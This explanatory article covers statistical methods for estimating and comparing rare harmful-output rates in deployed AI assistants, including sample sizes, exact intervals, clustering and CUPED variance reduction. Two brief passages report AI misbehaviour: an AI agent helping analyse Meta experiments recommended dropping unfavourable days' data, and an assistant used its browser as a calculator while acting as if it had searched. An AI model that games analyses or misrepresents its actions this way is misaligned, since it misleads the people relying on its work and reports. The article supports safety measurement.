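# Using A/B-testing statistics to estimate rare harmful outputs in deployed AI assistants

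## What is a harmful output rate, and what does an A/B test measure?

A harmful output rate is the share of an AI assistant's output that breaks a written safety policy. For a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, a harmful reply might give instructions for self-harm or confirm a frightened user's delusion. Developers want to know how often this happens, and whether it will happen more often with a new version than with the old one. Consumer technology companies compare versions of a product using a standard method called an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to versions. They developed the statistics for these tests around clicks, revenue and listening time, which users produce in large amounts. A harmful reply may occur only once in ten thousand conversations, or once in ten million, and statistics that work well for clicks can fail at such low rates.

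### How an A/B test works

In 2012, an employee working on Microsoft's Bing search engine proposed a longer headline for its ads. A developer later tested the idea by showing the new ads to a random subset of users while the others continued to see the old ones. The change increased revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, opens with this example of an A/B test. In an A/B test, the existing version is the control, the changed version is the treatment, and each is an arm of the experiment.

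Software assigns each user to an arm, typically by running the user's identifier through a hash function, a formula whose results look random but are always the same for the same input. A returning user therefore gets the same version, and one user's arm can't be used to predict another's.

The assignment has to be random because people who choose a version for themselves differ from people who don't. Kohavi and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who see more error messages cancel less often, because heavy users see more errors and also stay longer. Similarly, if the people who choose to switch to a new assistant model are heavy users with difficult questions, they will probably get more harmful replies under any model, and the new one will look worse than it is. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of people, apart from chance differences.

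The standard error measures the luck. The platform logs what users do, reduces each user's log to one number (the metric), and averages that number over each arm. The treatment average minus the control average is the estimated effect. A different random split would have given a slightly different answer, and for two independent arms of n users each, Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the variance of the difference, whose square root is the standard error:

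SE = √((σ²_control + σ²_treatment) / n)

Here σ² is the variance of the metric from user to user. The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose 40% of users return the next day. A yes-or-no metric with rate p has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.24. With a million users in each arm, the standard error is √(0.48 / 1,000,000), or about 0.07 percentage points. If the test measured a rise from 40% to 40.2%, the confidence interval for the difference would exclude zero.

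*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that experiments at Bing, Google and LinkedIn commonly include more than a million users, and that each company runs over 20,000 experiments a year. It also states that detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many users, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users.

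After a test, the music service Spotify decides whether to launch the change using a rule described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024). In the paper's example, the change should increase the minutes of music that people play, without cutting podcast minutes by more than a tolerated amount or raising the share of users whose app crashes. Spotify also checks that the relative sizes of the arms match what the randomisation should have produced, because a mismatch suggests that the experiment is broken.

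Launch decisions should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration that the team fixed before the experiment began. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) recommend this long-standing practice in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, which describes an AI agent that helps staff at Meta analyse experiments. In several sessions, the agent recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days.

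Platforms have added variance reduction, sequential testing and guardrail metrics to this basic design. Variance reduction subtracts the part of a metric that earlier data predict. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reports that one such method, CUPED, cut variance at Bing by about half. Sequential testing keeps error rates under control however often people check the results. Without it, stopping at the first significant result can more than double the false alarms within 10,000 observations, as *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows. A guardrail metric need not improve in an experiment but must not worsen beyond a set limit.

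### What goes in the denominator

A harmful output rate is the number of harmful outputs divided by the total number of outputs, and both numbers depend on choices about what to count.

The written policy determines which outputs count in the numerator. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's Violative View Rate as the estimated proportion of video views that break the site's rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that this rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025. Views of gambling videos that had been acceptable now counted as violations. An assistant's rate can also change when its developer revises the policy, so comparisons over time need to use the same version of the policy.

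The choice of denominator is a bigger problem, because the same events can yield very different rates. Suppose an assistant has a million users in a week, each with five conversations of ten replies, and 500 of the 50 million replies are harmful. If each harmful reply goes to a different person, one user in 2,000 has received one. If they all go to just 50 people, who each receive ten over two conversations, the rate is one user in 20,000.

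| Unit | Total in the week | Harmful, if spread out | Harmful, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 50 million | 500 (1 in 100,000) | 500 (1 in 100,000) |
| Conversation | 5 million | 500 (1 in 10,000) | 100 (1 in 50,000) |
| User-week (one user, one week) | 1 million | 500 (1 in 2,000) | 50 (1 in 20,000) |

If harmful replies occur independently at a rate p, a user who receives m replies gets at least one harmful reply with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is close to mp when mp is small. The spread-out column shows this case. Real harm is probably closer to the other column, because a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Converting a rate from one unit to another therefore requires knowing how harmful replies cluster.

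Measuring harm per reply instead of per user can reverse a comparison. Suppose a new model makes people chat twice as long, and all the extra replies are harmless. The rate per reply halves, although there are as many harmful replies as before. If the extra replies are instead as likely to be harmful as the old ones, the rate per reply stays the same, but more users see a harmful reply. Under a launch rule based only on the rate per reply, the first change would count as an improvement and the harm to additional users in the second would go undetected.

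Social media companies mostly count exposures, so a post counts once each time someone sees it. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of pollutants in the air people breathe. Facebook estimates this measure, which it calls prevalence, by sampling views and labelling what they contained. For a chatbot, the number of exposures is close to the number of replies, because usually one person reads each reply. The two numbers differ when a filter blocks a reply before the user sees it, or when a user posts a screenshot that thousands read.

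The choice of unit also affects the standard error. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) distinguishes the randomisation unit, which the platform assigns to an arm, from the analysis unit, over which it averages. Most experiments randomise users, but experiments on products for companies often have to randomise whole customer accounts, because colleagues under one contract need the same features. A reply is a smaller unit than a user or an account, and replies to the same person resemble one another, so the standard error should not treat them as independent.

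Treating 50 million replies as 50 million independent observations therefore gives too narrow an interval. Deng and colleagues give the correction for the simple case in which every user has m replies. The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between users. In the concentrated week above, m is 50 and ρ is about 0.18, so the factor is about ten, and the 500 harmful replies carry only as much information as about 50 independent events. The correction widens the 95% interval for the weekly count from about 456–544 to about 360–640.

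### Distress is not the same as a bad reply

A published rate for an assistant depends on which signs it counts and whether it is a share of users or of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The message share is a third of the user share, even though it also includes implicit indicators. The gap was wider for possible signs of psychosis or mania, at 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people (Dawn, *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, 2025).

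None of these is a harmful output rate. They count people in distress, and a person in distress can get a good reply. The rate of bad replies is a further fraction:

bad replies per message = share of messages in the situation × share of those messages that get a bad reply

For the second factor on live traffic, OpenAI gave only relative changes. After an update to the model, it estimated, replies that did not fully comply with its guidelines became 65% less frequent in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% less frequent where users showed emotional reliance on the chatbot. A 65% cut fits a fall from 10% to 3.5%. It fits a fall from 0.1% to 0.035% equally well. Multiplied by the 0.05% of messages, the first would leave 17.5 bad replies per million messages and the second fewer than 0.2, a hundredfold range that the published figures cannot narrow. (Falling short of full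 compliance is also a wider category than doing harm.)

Test scores can't fill the gap. The updated model complied with the guidelines in 91% of more than a thousand difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, but that doesn't make the missing factor 9%. OpenAI built such tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A hard test shows whether a model has improved on hard cases, but its error rate is not a proportion of real-world conversations.

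### Level and difference

Estimating how often a harmful output occurs (a level) requires a different study design from testing whether a new model is worse than the old one (a difference).

Estimating a level requires a probability sample, in which every reply in live traffic has a known chance of selection, so that the harmful share of the sample estimates the harmful share of the whole. OpenAI has published some levels of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations uniformly and had another model grade the last reply in each. One fault they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the assistant uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. That figure is usable for the population sampled, which excluded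 business customers, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rate in the excluded traffic could be higher or lower.

Randomisation lets an A/B test estimate the difference between two models' rates even when the users are not representative. If a developer tests a new model only in Canada, the gap between the arms is a fair estimate of the model's effect on Canadians, but neither arm's rate estimates the worldwide level. Good samples of traffic from the month before a launch and the month after can estimate the rate in each month, but the difference between them is a doubtful estimate of the model's effect because other things changed too. Williams and colleagues found that in the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than from one deployment to the next. They caution that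 developers also adjust the instructions around a model while it is in service, which complicates this comparison. An A/B test runs both models in the same weeks, so seasons, news and shifts in usage affect both arms alike.

A single A/B test can estimate both the harmful output rate and the difference in that rate between arms if its users are a random sample of all users and someone labels a probability sample of replies from each arm. When harms are rare, the labelling is difficult, and there may be no harmful replies to find.

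### Three shortages

Even a rate of one in a million can produce many harmful conversations when an assistant is widely used. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If each had held one conversation a week, that rate would have produced 800 harmful conversations every week. A developer could still miss all of them, for reasons that need separate remedies.

An A/B test may contain too few harmful outputs to estimate their rate. If one conversation in a million is harmful, an experiment with 100,000 conversations in each arm will contain an average of 0.1 harmful conversations per arm. Even perfect labelling would not help, because most such experiments would contain no harmful conversations. According to Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), the true rate must be at least about 0.003%, or three in 100,000, for a sample of 100,000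 conversations to have a 95% chance of containing even one event. OpenAI's replay method, which regenerates replies in past conversations with an unreleased model, has a similar limit of one in 200,000 messages, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026). To measure rarer events, a developer needs more traffic or some way to learn more from each conversation.

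In other cases, the harmful events are in the traffic, but the team has labeled too few conversations to find them. If a billion conversations include a thousand harmful ones, no team will read them all, and a random sample of ten thousand has about a 1% chance of including even one that is harmful. More traffic wouldn't help this team, but choosing more carefully which conversations to label might.

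The labels can also be wrong, sometimes more often than the assistant produces harmful outputs. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which altered the labels they gave to sampled posts. A larger sample labeled under the old training would have narrowed the interval around the old figure without bringing that figure closer to the new one.

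## How much traffic does it take to see or compare a rare harm?

How well a team can estimate a harmful output rate, or compare two, depends on how many harmful conversations it expects to collect. A harm that is one-tenth as common therefore takes about ten times as much traffic to measure equally well. We assume for now that every label is correct and that one harmful conversation doesn't make others more likely.

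### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a team reads n conversations and finds nothing harmful. If the true rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. A high rate makes a clean sample unlikely, so the team can rule out every rate at which a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. The largest rate left standing solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a million conversations include no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 in a million. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the team would need 30 million conversations with no harmful ones.

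A model that sometimes produces harmful outputs can still return a clean sample, which people easily misread as evidence that the rate is close to zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a model with a known rate of harm would pass. At a rate of one harmful output in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 would contain none 37% of the time. Public test sets are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of adversarial prompts, has 520, so a clean run puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the rate. That bound holds only for prompts like those in the set.

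Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. If the true rate is either one in 100,000 or half that, a clean sample of 100,000 conversations is only about 1.6 times as probable under the lower rate, which makes it weak evidence for that rate. For a clean sample to be ten times as probable under the lower rate, it would need about 460,000 conversations.

### A handful of events

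When the team does find harmful conversations, the same reasoning gives both an upper and a lower limit on the rate. The upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding that many or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding that many or more. These limits form the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is called "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities instead of approximating them with a bell curve. For rare events in large samples, the simpler Poisson distribution gives practically the same limits. If λ events are expected, the probability of seeing k is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

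| Harmful conversations found in a million | Exact 95% interval, per million | Normal approximation, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 80 to 120 |

(The top row has 3.7 where the rule of three has 3, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

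A single event leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of about 200, and ten events narrow that to a factor of four. At such low counts, each new incident visibly moves the interval. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) computed Clopper-Pearson intervals while repeatedly sampling replies to one prompt. At a low temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choice less random, no harmful reply appeared and the lower limit stayed at zero. At a higher temperature, four harmful replies appeared and the limits jumped.

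For planning, it helps to fix the error as a fraction of the rate. An error of 0.01 percentage points is small for a rate of 1% and useless for a rate of one in 100,000. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, give the sample size for a relative error ε as

n = 1.96² (1 − p) / (ε² p)

If one in 100,000 conversations is harmful, estimating that rate to within 50% takes 1.5 million conversations, and estimating it to within 10% takes 38 million. Those samples contain on average about 15 and 384 harmful conversations, and the same two counts apply to any rare rate. These figures use the normal approximation. For an error of 40%, McGrath and Burke find that the Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 40% more data than the approximation suggests.

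### Comparing two arms

Comparing two harm rates takes more data than bounding one, because the estimated difference includes noise from both arms. For a rare harm, the variance p(1 − p) of a yes-or-no outcome is almost exactly p. With n conversations in each arm, the standard error of the difference is therefore about √((p₁ + p₂) / n), where p₁ is the control rate and p₂ is the treatment rate.

A test at the usual 5% level flags a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, chance would push the estimate below the line half the time. Adding another 0.84 standard errors raises the probability of detection to 80%. Setting the gap equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

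n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

If one in 100,000 conversations is harmful at baseline, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 2.4 million conversations per arm, and detecting a 10% rise takes about 165 million. The expected number of harmful conversations in the control arm is about 24 in the first case and about 1,650 in the second.

| Baseline rate | To find a doubling | To find a 50% rise | To find a 10% rise |
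|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 780,000 | 16.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 7.8 million | 165 million |
| 1 in a million | 24 million | 78 million | 1.65 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 235 million | 780 million | 16.5 billion |

These figures are conversations per arm for equal-sized arms, with one analysis at the end (repeated analyses need a stricter significance threshold) and no variance reduction such as CUPED.

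An experiment of ordinary size at a large platform could detect a doubling of a harm that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations. The bottom right corner of the table requires 33 billion conversations across the two arms, or about 41 weeks of ChatGPT's traffic if each of its 800 million users has one conversation a week. Undetected changes can still matter. At 800 million conversations a week and a baseline of one in 100,000, a 10% rise means 800 more harmful conversations every week.

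Offline tests have the same difficulty at much higher rates. Kaur calculates that a developer needs 4,670 prompts per arm to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, but the largest of the eight test sets in that paper has only 2,100. A set of that size can still bound a single model's rate, since 299 prompts with no harmful outputs are enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

### Where the bell curve misleads

The ordinary A/B-test interval relies on the average being normally distributed. With few events it isn't, because the count can't fall below zero and its distribution has a long tail to the right.

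The standard error is also an estimate, and it shrinks when the count happens to be low. Suppose a sample should contain ten harmful conversations on average. The 95% normal interval lies entirely below the true rate 6.7% of the time and entirely above it 0.7% of the time, when each should happen 2.5% of the time, so its errors mostly understate the harm. If the sample contains no events, the interval shrinks to the single point zero. McGrath and Burke give an example with about 600 observations and a true rate of one in 10,000, where the normal interval contains the true rate only 5.8% of the time because the other 94% of samples contain no events.

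Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, suggest that the approximation is safe when each arm has at least 355 × s² users, where s is the metric's skewness, or how lopsided its distribution is. The rule is meant to keep each of the two error rates between 2% and 3%. Revenue per user at Bing had a skewness of 17.9, so each arm would need about 114,000 users. For a rare yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the skewness is about 1/√p, so the rule becomes n > 355/p, which means each arm should be large enough to expect about 355 events. If the outcome occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, the skewness is about 316 and each arm needs at least 35.5 million conversations.

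The rule works for rare events. If the count follows a Poisson distribution with 355 expected events, the normal interval falls below the true value 2.8% of the time and above it 2.2% of the time.

Kohavi and colleagues make an exception for two arms of equal size, where the skewness of one arm cancels that of the other. But a cautious developer might well give a new model to 1% of users first. *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how unequal arms affect the t-test, the standard test for a difference in averages. False alarms in one direction become too common, and those in the other too rare. In data on how many videos users of a large platform published, with 9,000 users and one arm five times the size of the other, the two false alarm rates were about 5% and 1.2%, when each should have been 2.5%. These errors partly offset each other, so a team that checks only the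 total false alarm rate may miss the problem.

The t-test's lopsided errors are a problem for safety testing because the test more often errs by calling the new model safer. Suppose the new model gets a million conversations, the old one gets 99 million, and both produce a harmful output once in 100,000 conversations. The t-test will wrongly declare the new model safer about 6.6% of the time and more harmful about 0.8% of the time. For the same reason, it is slow to detect a new model that really is more harmful.

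A platform can check its own data for such problems. Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, took logs of 50 types of event from about two million users of a consumer app and, for each type, randomly split the users into two groups 5,000 times. Because the groups differed only by chance, the p-values should have spread evenly between zero and one. They did for most event types, but not for several others. Rarer events tended to do worse, though the rank correlation was only about 0.45, and skewness was no better a predictor, at 0.43. Rarity is therefore a reason to run the check, but it doesn't reliably predict which event types will fail.

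### Testing how the events split

A simple exact test exists for comparing two samples when events are rare, although *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) says that the exact binomial test for a single sample has no straightforward two-sample equivalent. According to the paper, this is why digital experimenters almost always use the t-test.

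*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to compare failure rates in Microsoft's cloud service Azure, where engineers want to know whether a software update makes customers' machines fail more often. If the two arms have the same underlying rate, the probability that each failure occurs in the treatment arm equals that arm's share of the total running time. Given the total number of failures, the number in the treatment arm therefore follows a binomial distribution that doesn't depend on the unknown failure rate.

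The same test works with conversations in place of running time. If both arms have the same number of conversations and the models are equally harmful, each harmful conversation is equally likely to come from either arm, like a coin flip. Suppose the control arm has two harmful conversations and the treatment arm has nine. The chance of nine or more heads in eleven flips is 67/2,048, or 3.3%, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.065. The normal approximation gives 0.035. A team using the usual 5% threshold would therefore call the new model worse under the approximation but not under the exact test, and the exact test is the one to trust. Its p-value is the same whether each arm had a million conversations or a hundred million.

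By the same coin-flip calculation, an experiment needs at least six harmful conversations in total to reach the 5% significance level. If there are five and all land in one arm, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625. With six, it is 0.031.

The test works just as well with unequal arms. If the treatment arm gets 1% of the traffic, and four of 100 harmful conversations land there, the one-sided p-value is 1.8%. The exact test has a little less power than the formula assumes, because counts are whole numbers. With the formula's 2.4 million conversations per arm, it detects a doubling from one in 100,000 a little over three-quarters of the time instead of 80%, so the formula is still good enough for planning.

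### Harm that comes in runs

The calculations so far assume that conversations are independent. In practice, one distressed user may return every evening to an assistant that keeps giving the same bad advice. Pandey and colleagues deal with the same pattern when one physical computer fails and takes down every virtual machine on it. If failures come in runs of a fixed length l, the mean number of failures is l times the mean number of runs, but the variance is l² times the variance of the number of runs.

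If 50 harmful conversations come in ten runs of five, each from a different user, they amount to only ten independent events. The standard error of the count is √(10 × 25), or about 16, compared with about 7 for 50 independent events. The exact confidence interval for ten runs is 4.8 to 18.4, or 24 to 92 harmful conversations. Treating all 50 conversations as independent would give an interval of 37 to 66.

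Counting runs instead of conversations can change the result of a comparison. If 35 of the 50 conversations fall in the treatment arm, the coin-flip test gives a p-value of 0.007, which looks like strong evidence against the new model. When the same data are counted as runs, the split is seven to three and the p-value is 0.34.

In this example, clustering multiplies the variance by five, a factor called the design effect. The required sample grows by the same factor, so detecting a doubling from a base rate of one in 100,000 takes about 12 million conversations per arm.

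Clustering also weakens the evidence from a clean sample, one that contains no harm. If a sample of n conversations includes every conversation of the users in it, and harm comes in runs of five, the expected number of runs is np/5 and the upper bound becomes 15/n instead of 3/n. A clean sample of a million conversations would then rule out only rates above 15 in a million. A thin random sample of conversations from a huge population mostly avoids this problem, since it rarely picks the same user twice. A clean sample also can't show how harm clusters, so the team has to take the run length from earlier data.

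The recommended practice is to report the exact Clopper-Pearson interval for the raw counts alongside an interval from a model that includes the clustering. Kaur advises against dividing n by the design effect and putting the result into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials.

Test reports seldom give enough detail for either. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic ran 328 prompts, sampled five replies to each, and reported four prompts with a reply worse than a standard refusal. Those counts give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a reply. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were bad, so readers can't calculate the share of bad replies, which is closer to what users experience.

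Real users don't come in neat groups of equal size, so the simple formula for the design effect rarely applies. Deng and colleagues use the delta method, which approximates the variance of a ratio from the variances of its parts. An experiment that randomises users but reports a rate per conversation has such a ratio: harmful conversations per user divided by conversations per user. Let S be a user's number of harmful conversations, N the same user's total, and R the overall rate. S − RN is then the user's harmful count minus the count one would expect from someone that active. With K users in an arm,

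variance of the rate ≈ variance of (S − RN) / (K × average N²)

where "average N²" means the square of the average.

Deng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 1,000 users whose activity varied widely. The actual standard deviation of the estimated rate across the data sets was 0.0090. Treating every observation as independent gave a standard error of 0.0052, while the delta method gave 0.0091.

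When harm is rare, RN is tiny and the formula simplifies. The standard error of the harmful count is roughly the square root of the sum of S² over users, and the effective number of events is

(sum of S)² / (sum of S²)

For ten users with five harmful conversations each, the effective number is 2,500/250, or ten. If 30 users have one each and another has 20, the total is still 50, but the effective number is 2,500/430, or about six, even though 31 people were affected. One very active user can account for most of the uncertainty in a comparison.

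The delta method corrects the width of the interval, but the interval still relies on a normal approximation, and six effective events are far too few for that. A permutation test avoids this problem by randomly reassigning whole users to the two arms thousands of times and counting how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. The team could instead apply the coin-flip test to affected users rather than conversations, which is simpler but would miss a new model that harms the same number of people but harms each of them more often.

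## Does variance reduction help when almost every outcome is zero?

For ordinary metrics, platforms often use CUPED to cut the traffic they need. It removes differences between users that can be predicted from earlier data. For a rare harmful output, CUPED usually removes almost nothing, because very little of the noise is predictable. Dropping the conversations that a change could not have affected works much better, but only when the change affects few conversations.

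### How CUPED works

Suppose a search engine records Y, the number of searches each user makes during an experiment, and X, the number the same user made in the month before. By chance, one arm will have slightly more heavy searchers than the other, and X shows by how much. CUPED replaces each user's Y with

Y − θ(X − mean of X)

where θ is a constant. The treatment can't change what people did before it began, so the expected gap in X between the arms is zero. The adjustment therefore leaves the expected difference in Y alone, whatever the value of θ. The variance of the adjusted metric is

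Var(Y) + θ² Var(X) − 2θ Cov(X, Y)

This is smallest when θ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), the slope of a regression of Y on X. With that slope, the variance becomes

Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. As Miller (2022), in *You Can’t Spell CUPED Without Frisch-Waugh-Lovell*, points out, an ordinary regression of Y on the treatment and the earlier data gives the same test in large samples.

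Deng and colleagues reported that CUPED halved variance at Bing, which let an experiment reach the same power with half the users or in half the time. A correlation of 0.7 is enough for that reduction. CUPED suits metrics like searches per user because habits persist. Someone who searched 200 times last month will probably search a lot this month too.

CUPED helps less when past data are worse at predicting the metric. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* expresses the gain as a traffic multiplier, 1/(1 − ρ²), the factor by which traffic would have to grow to give the same precision without CUPED. In one part of a Microsoft product, more than 55% of metrics had a multiplier above 1.2, while in another part, more than 68% had a multiplier of 1.05 or less.

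A badly chosen θ can add noise. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* that a single slope estimated from all users more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance. They favour a separate slope for each arm. When harms are rare, though, a new model on 1% of traffic may produce too few harmful conversations to estimate a slope. A developer could instead fix θ in advance from older data, since any constant θ leaves the estimate unbiased.

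Developers who test several candidate models at once can also get too many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues gave each arm its own slope but averaged X over only the two arms being compared, the standard variance formula produced false alarms 9% to 18% of the time instead of 5%. Averaging X over all the arms solved the problem.

### The ceiling for a rare yes-or-no outcome

Imagine the best possible covariate (the general name for a variable like X): one that gives the true probability of harm, p(X), for each conversation before the assistant replies. If the overall rate is p, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

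p(1 − p) = Var(p(X)) + average of p(X)(1 − p(X))

The first part comes from differences in risk between conversations. The second is the luck of which risky conversations actually go wrong. Covariates can explain only the first part, so the largest share of the variance that CUPED can remove is

Var(p(X)) / (p(1 − p)) ≈ p × c²

where c is the coefficient of variation of the risk, its standard deviation divided by its mean.

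If one in 100,000 conversations is harmful and c is 10, which means that risk varies a great deal, the ceiling is 0.1%. With 2.4 million conversations per arm, each arm should contain 24 harmful ones on average. Random assignment spreads the risky conversations so evenly that an arm's expected count typically differs from 24 by only about 0.15. The actual count then typically differs from the expected count by about 4.9, by chance. Even with a perfect covariate, CUPED can correct only the 0.15 difference.

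For rare harms, the ceiling on variance reduction is also almost exactly the average risk predicted beforehand for the conversations that turned out to be harmful. Halving the variance would require that average to be about 50%, and most rare harms are far less predictable than that.

| Outcome | What the covariate shows beforehand | Largest cut in variance | Equivalent extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
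| User returns next day (40%) | Half of users have a 10% chance, half have 70% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Harm, 1 in 100,000 | Risk varies with c = 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm, 1 in 100,000 | 1% of conversations contain 90% of the harm | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Harm, 1 in 100,000 | All harm is in 1 conversation in 10,000, each with a 10% risk | 10% | 11% |
| Harm, 1 in 100,000 | All harm is in 1 conversation in 50,000, each with a 50% risk | 50% | 100% |

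The classifier in the third row flags 1% of the traffic and catches 90% of the harm, which would help greatly in choosing conversations to label. But fewer than one in 1,000 flagged conversations is harmful, so using the classifier in CUPED reduces variance by almost nothing.

### When the same users are harmed repeatedly

Past data are more useful when harm keeps happening to the same people. Suppose each user has harmful conversations at a steady weekly rate λ, which differs from user to user. If the events are otherwise independent, the variance of a user's weekly count is

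mean of λ + Var(λ)

Here too, the first term is the variance due to chance and the second is the variance due to differences between users. Let k be Var(λ) divided by the mean of λ. When few users are affected, k is roughly the weekly rate of the user behind a typical harmful conversation. Knowing every user's rate exactly would remove a fraction k/(1 + k) of the variance.

A platform doesn't know these rates, but it may have a count of each user's harmful conversations over the previous L weeks. The covariance of that count with the count during a one-week experiment is L × Var(λ), and the squared correlation works out as

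ρ² = k/(1 + k) × Lk/(1 + Lk)

If users average five conversations a week, one in 100,000 conversations is harmful, and the coefficient of variation between users is 10, then k is 0.005. The ceiling is 0.5%, and four weeks of history would remove only about 0.01% of the variance. If instead the same 50 people in every million average two harmful conversations a week and nobody else has any, then k is 2, the ceiling is 67%, and four weeks of history would remove 59% of the variance.

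That gain is large, but clustering had tripled the variance, and even knowing every user's rate perfectly would only bring the variance back to its level for independent events. The traffic requirements calculated earlier for independent conversations are therefore still close to the minimum.

The gain also depends on the same users having harmful conversations before and during the experiment. A user who has five bad conversations during one week of crisis, and none before or after, adds as much clustering as a user whose harm persists, but the previous month's data can't predict those conversations, and new users have no earlier data to predict from.

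Past conversations need labels too, but a classifier's scores can replace human labels. An inaccurate covariate makes the comparison less precise than an accurate one would, but doesn't bias it. Meta's *Improving Experiment Precision with Machine Learning* (2021) applies the same principle to a method that uses machine-learned predictions as the covariate. Meta tried the method on 48 of its metrics. The estimate remains valid even if the predictions are still wrong in very large samples.

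### Results on sparse metrics

Published tests on sparse outcomes mostly come from online commerce, where the outcomes are much more common than harmful replies. Even there, CUPED's gains can be small. Deng, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Variance Reduction Using In-Experiment Data*, measured whether visitors to Airbnb made a booking. Standard CUPED cut the variance by about 5% in search and recommendation experiments, and a machine-learning model with many covariates cut it by about 15%. The gains were small partly because people travel for different purposes at different times, so their past bookings only weakly predict later ones.

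The same researchers achieved reductions of 50% to 85% by replacing bookings with a model's running estimate of how close each user was to making one. The ceiling doesn't apply to this metric because it isn't a rare yes-or-no outcome.

A more striking apparent exception comes from *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021). In an experiment on 2.5 million users, a model built on 31 pre-experiment features cut the variance of a conversion metric by 88%. But the metric counted each user's conversions, rather than recording only whether the user converted. The published variance implies a standard deviation of about 17 conversions per user, while the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can never exceed 0.5. Some users evidently converted many times, and a model can learn to identify them. The result therefore doesn't indicate how much CUPED can reduce variance when measuring a harm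 that most users never encounter.

Some other remedies for noisy metrics would give misleading results for rare harms. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) reports that CUPED often fails to reduce sample sizes to a practical level for metrics with many zeros and a few very large values. It combines CUPED with trimming, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values. If 99.99% of users have no harmful conversations, trimming even 1% from each end would discard every harmful conversation and leave an average of zero in both arms.

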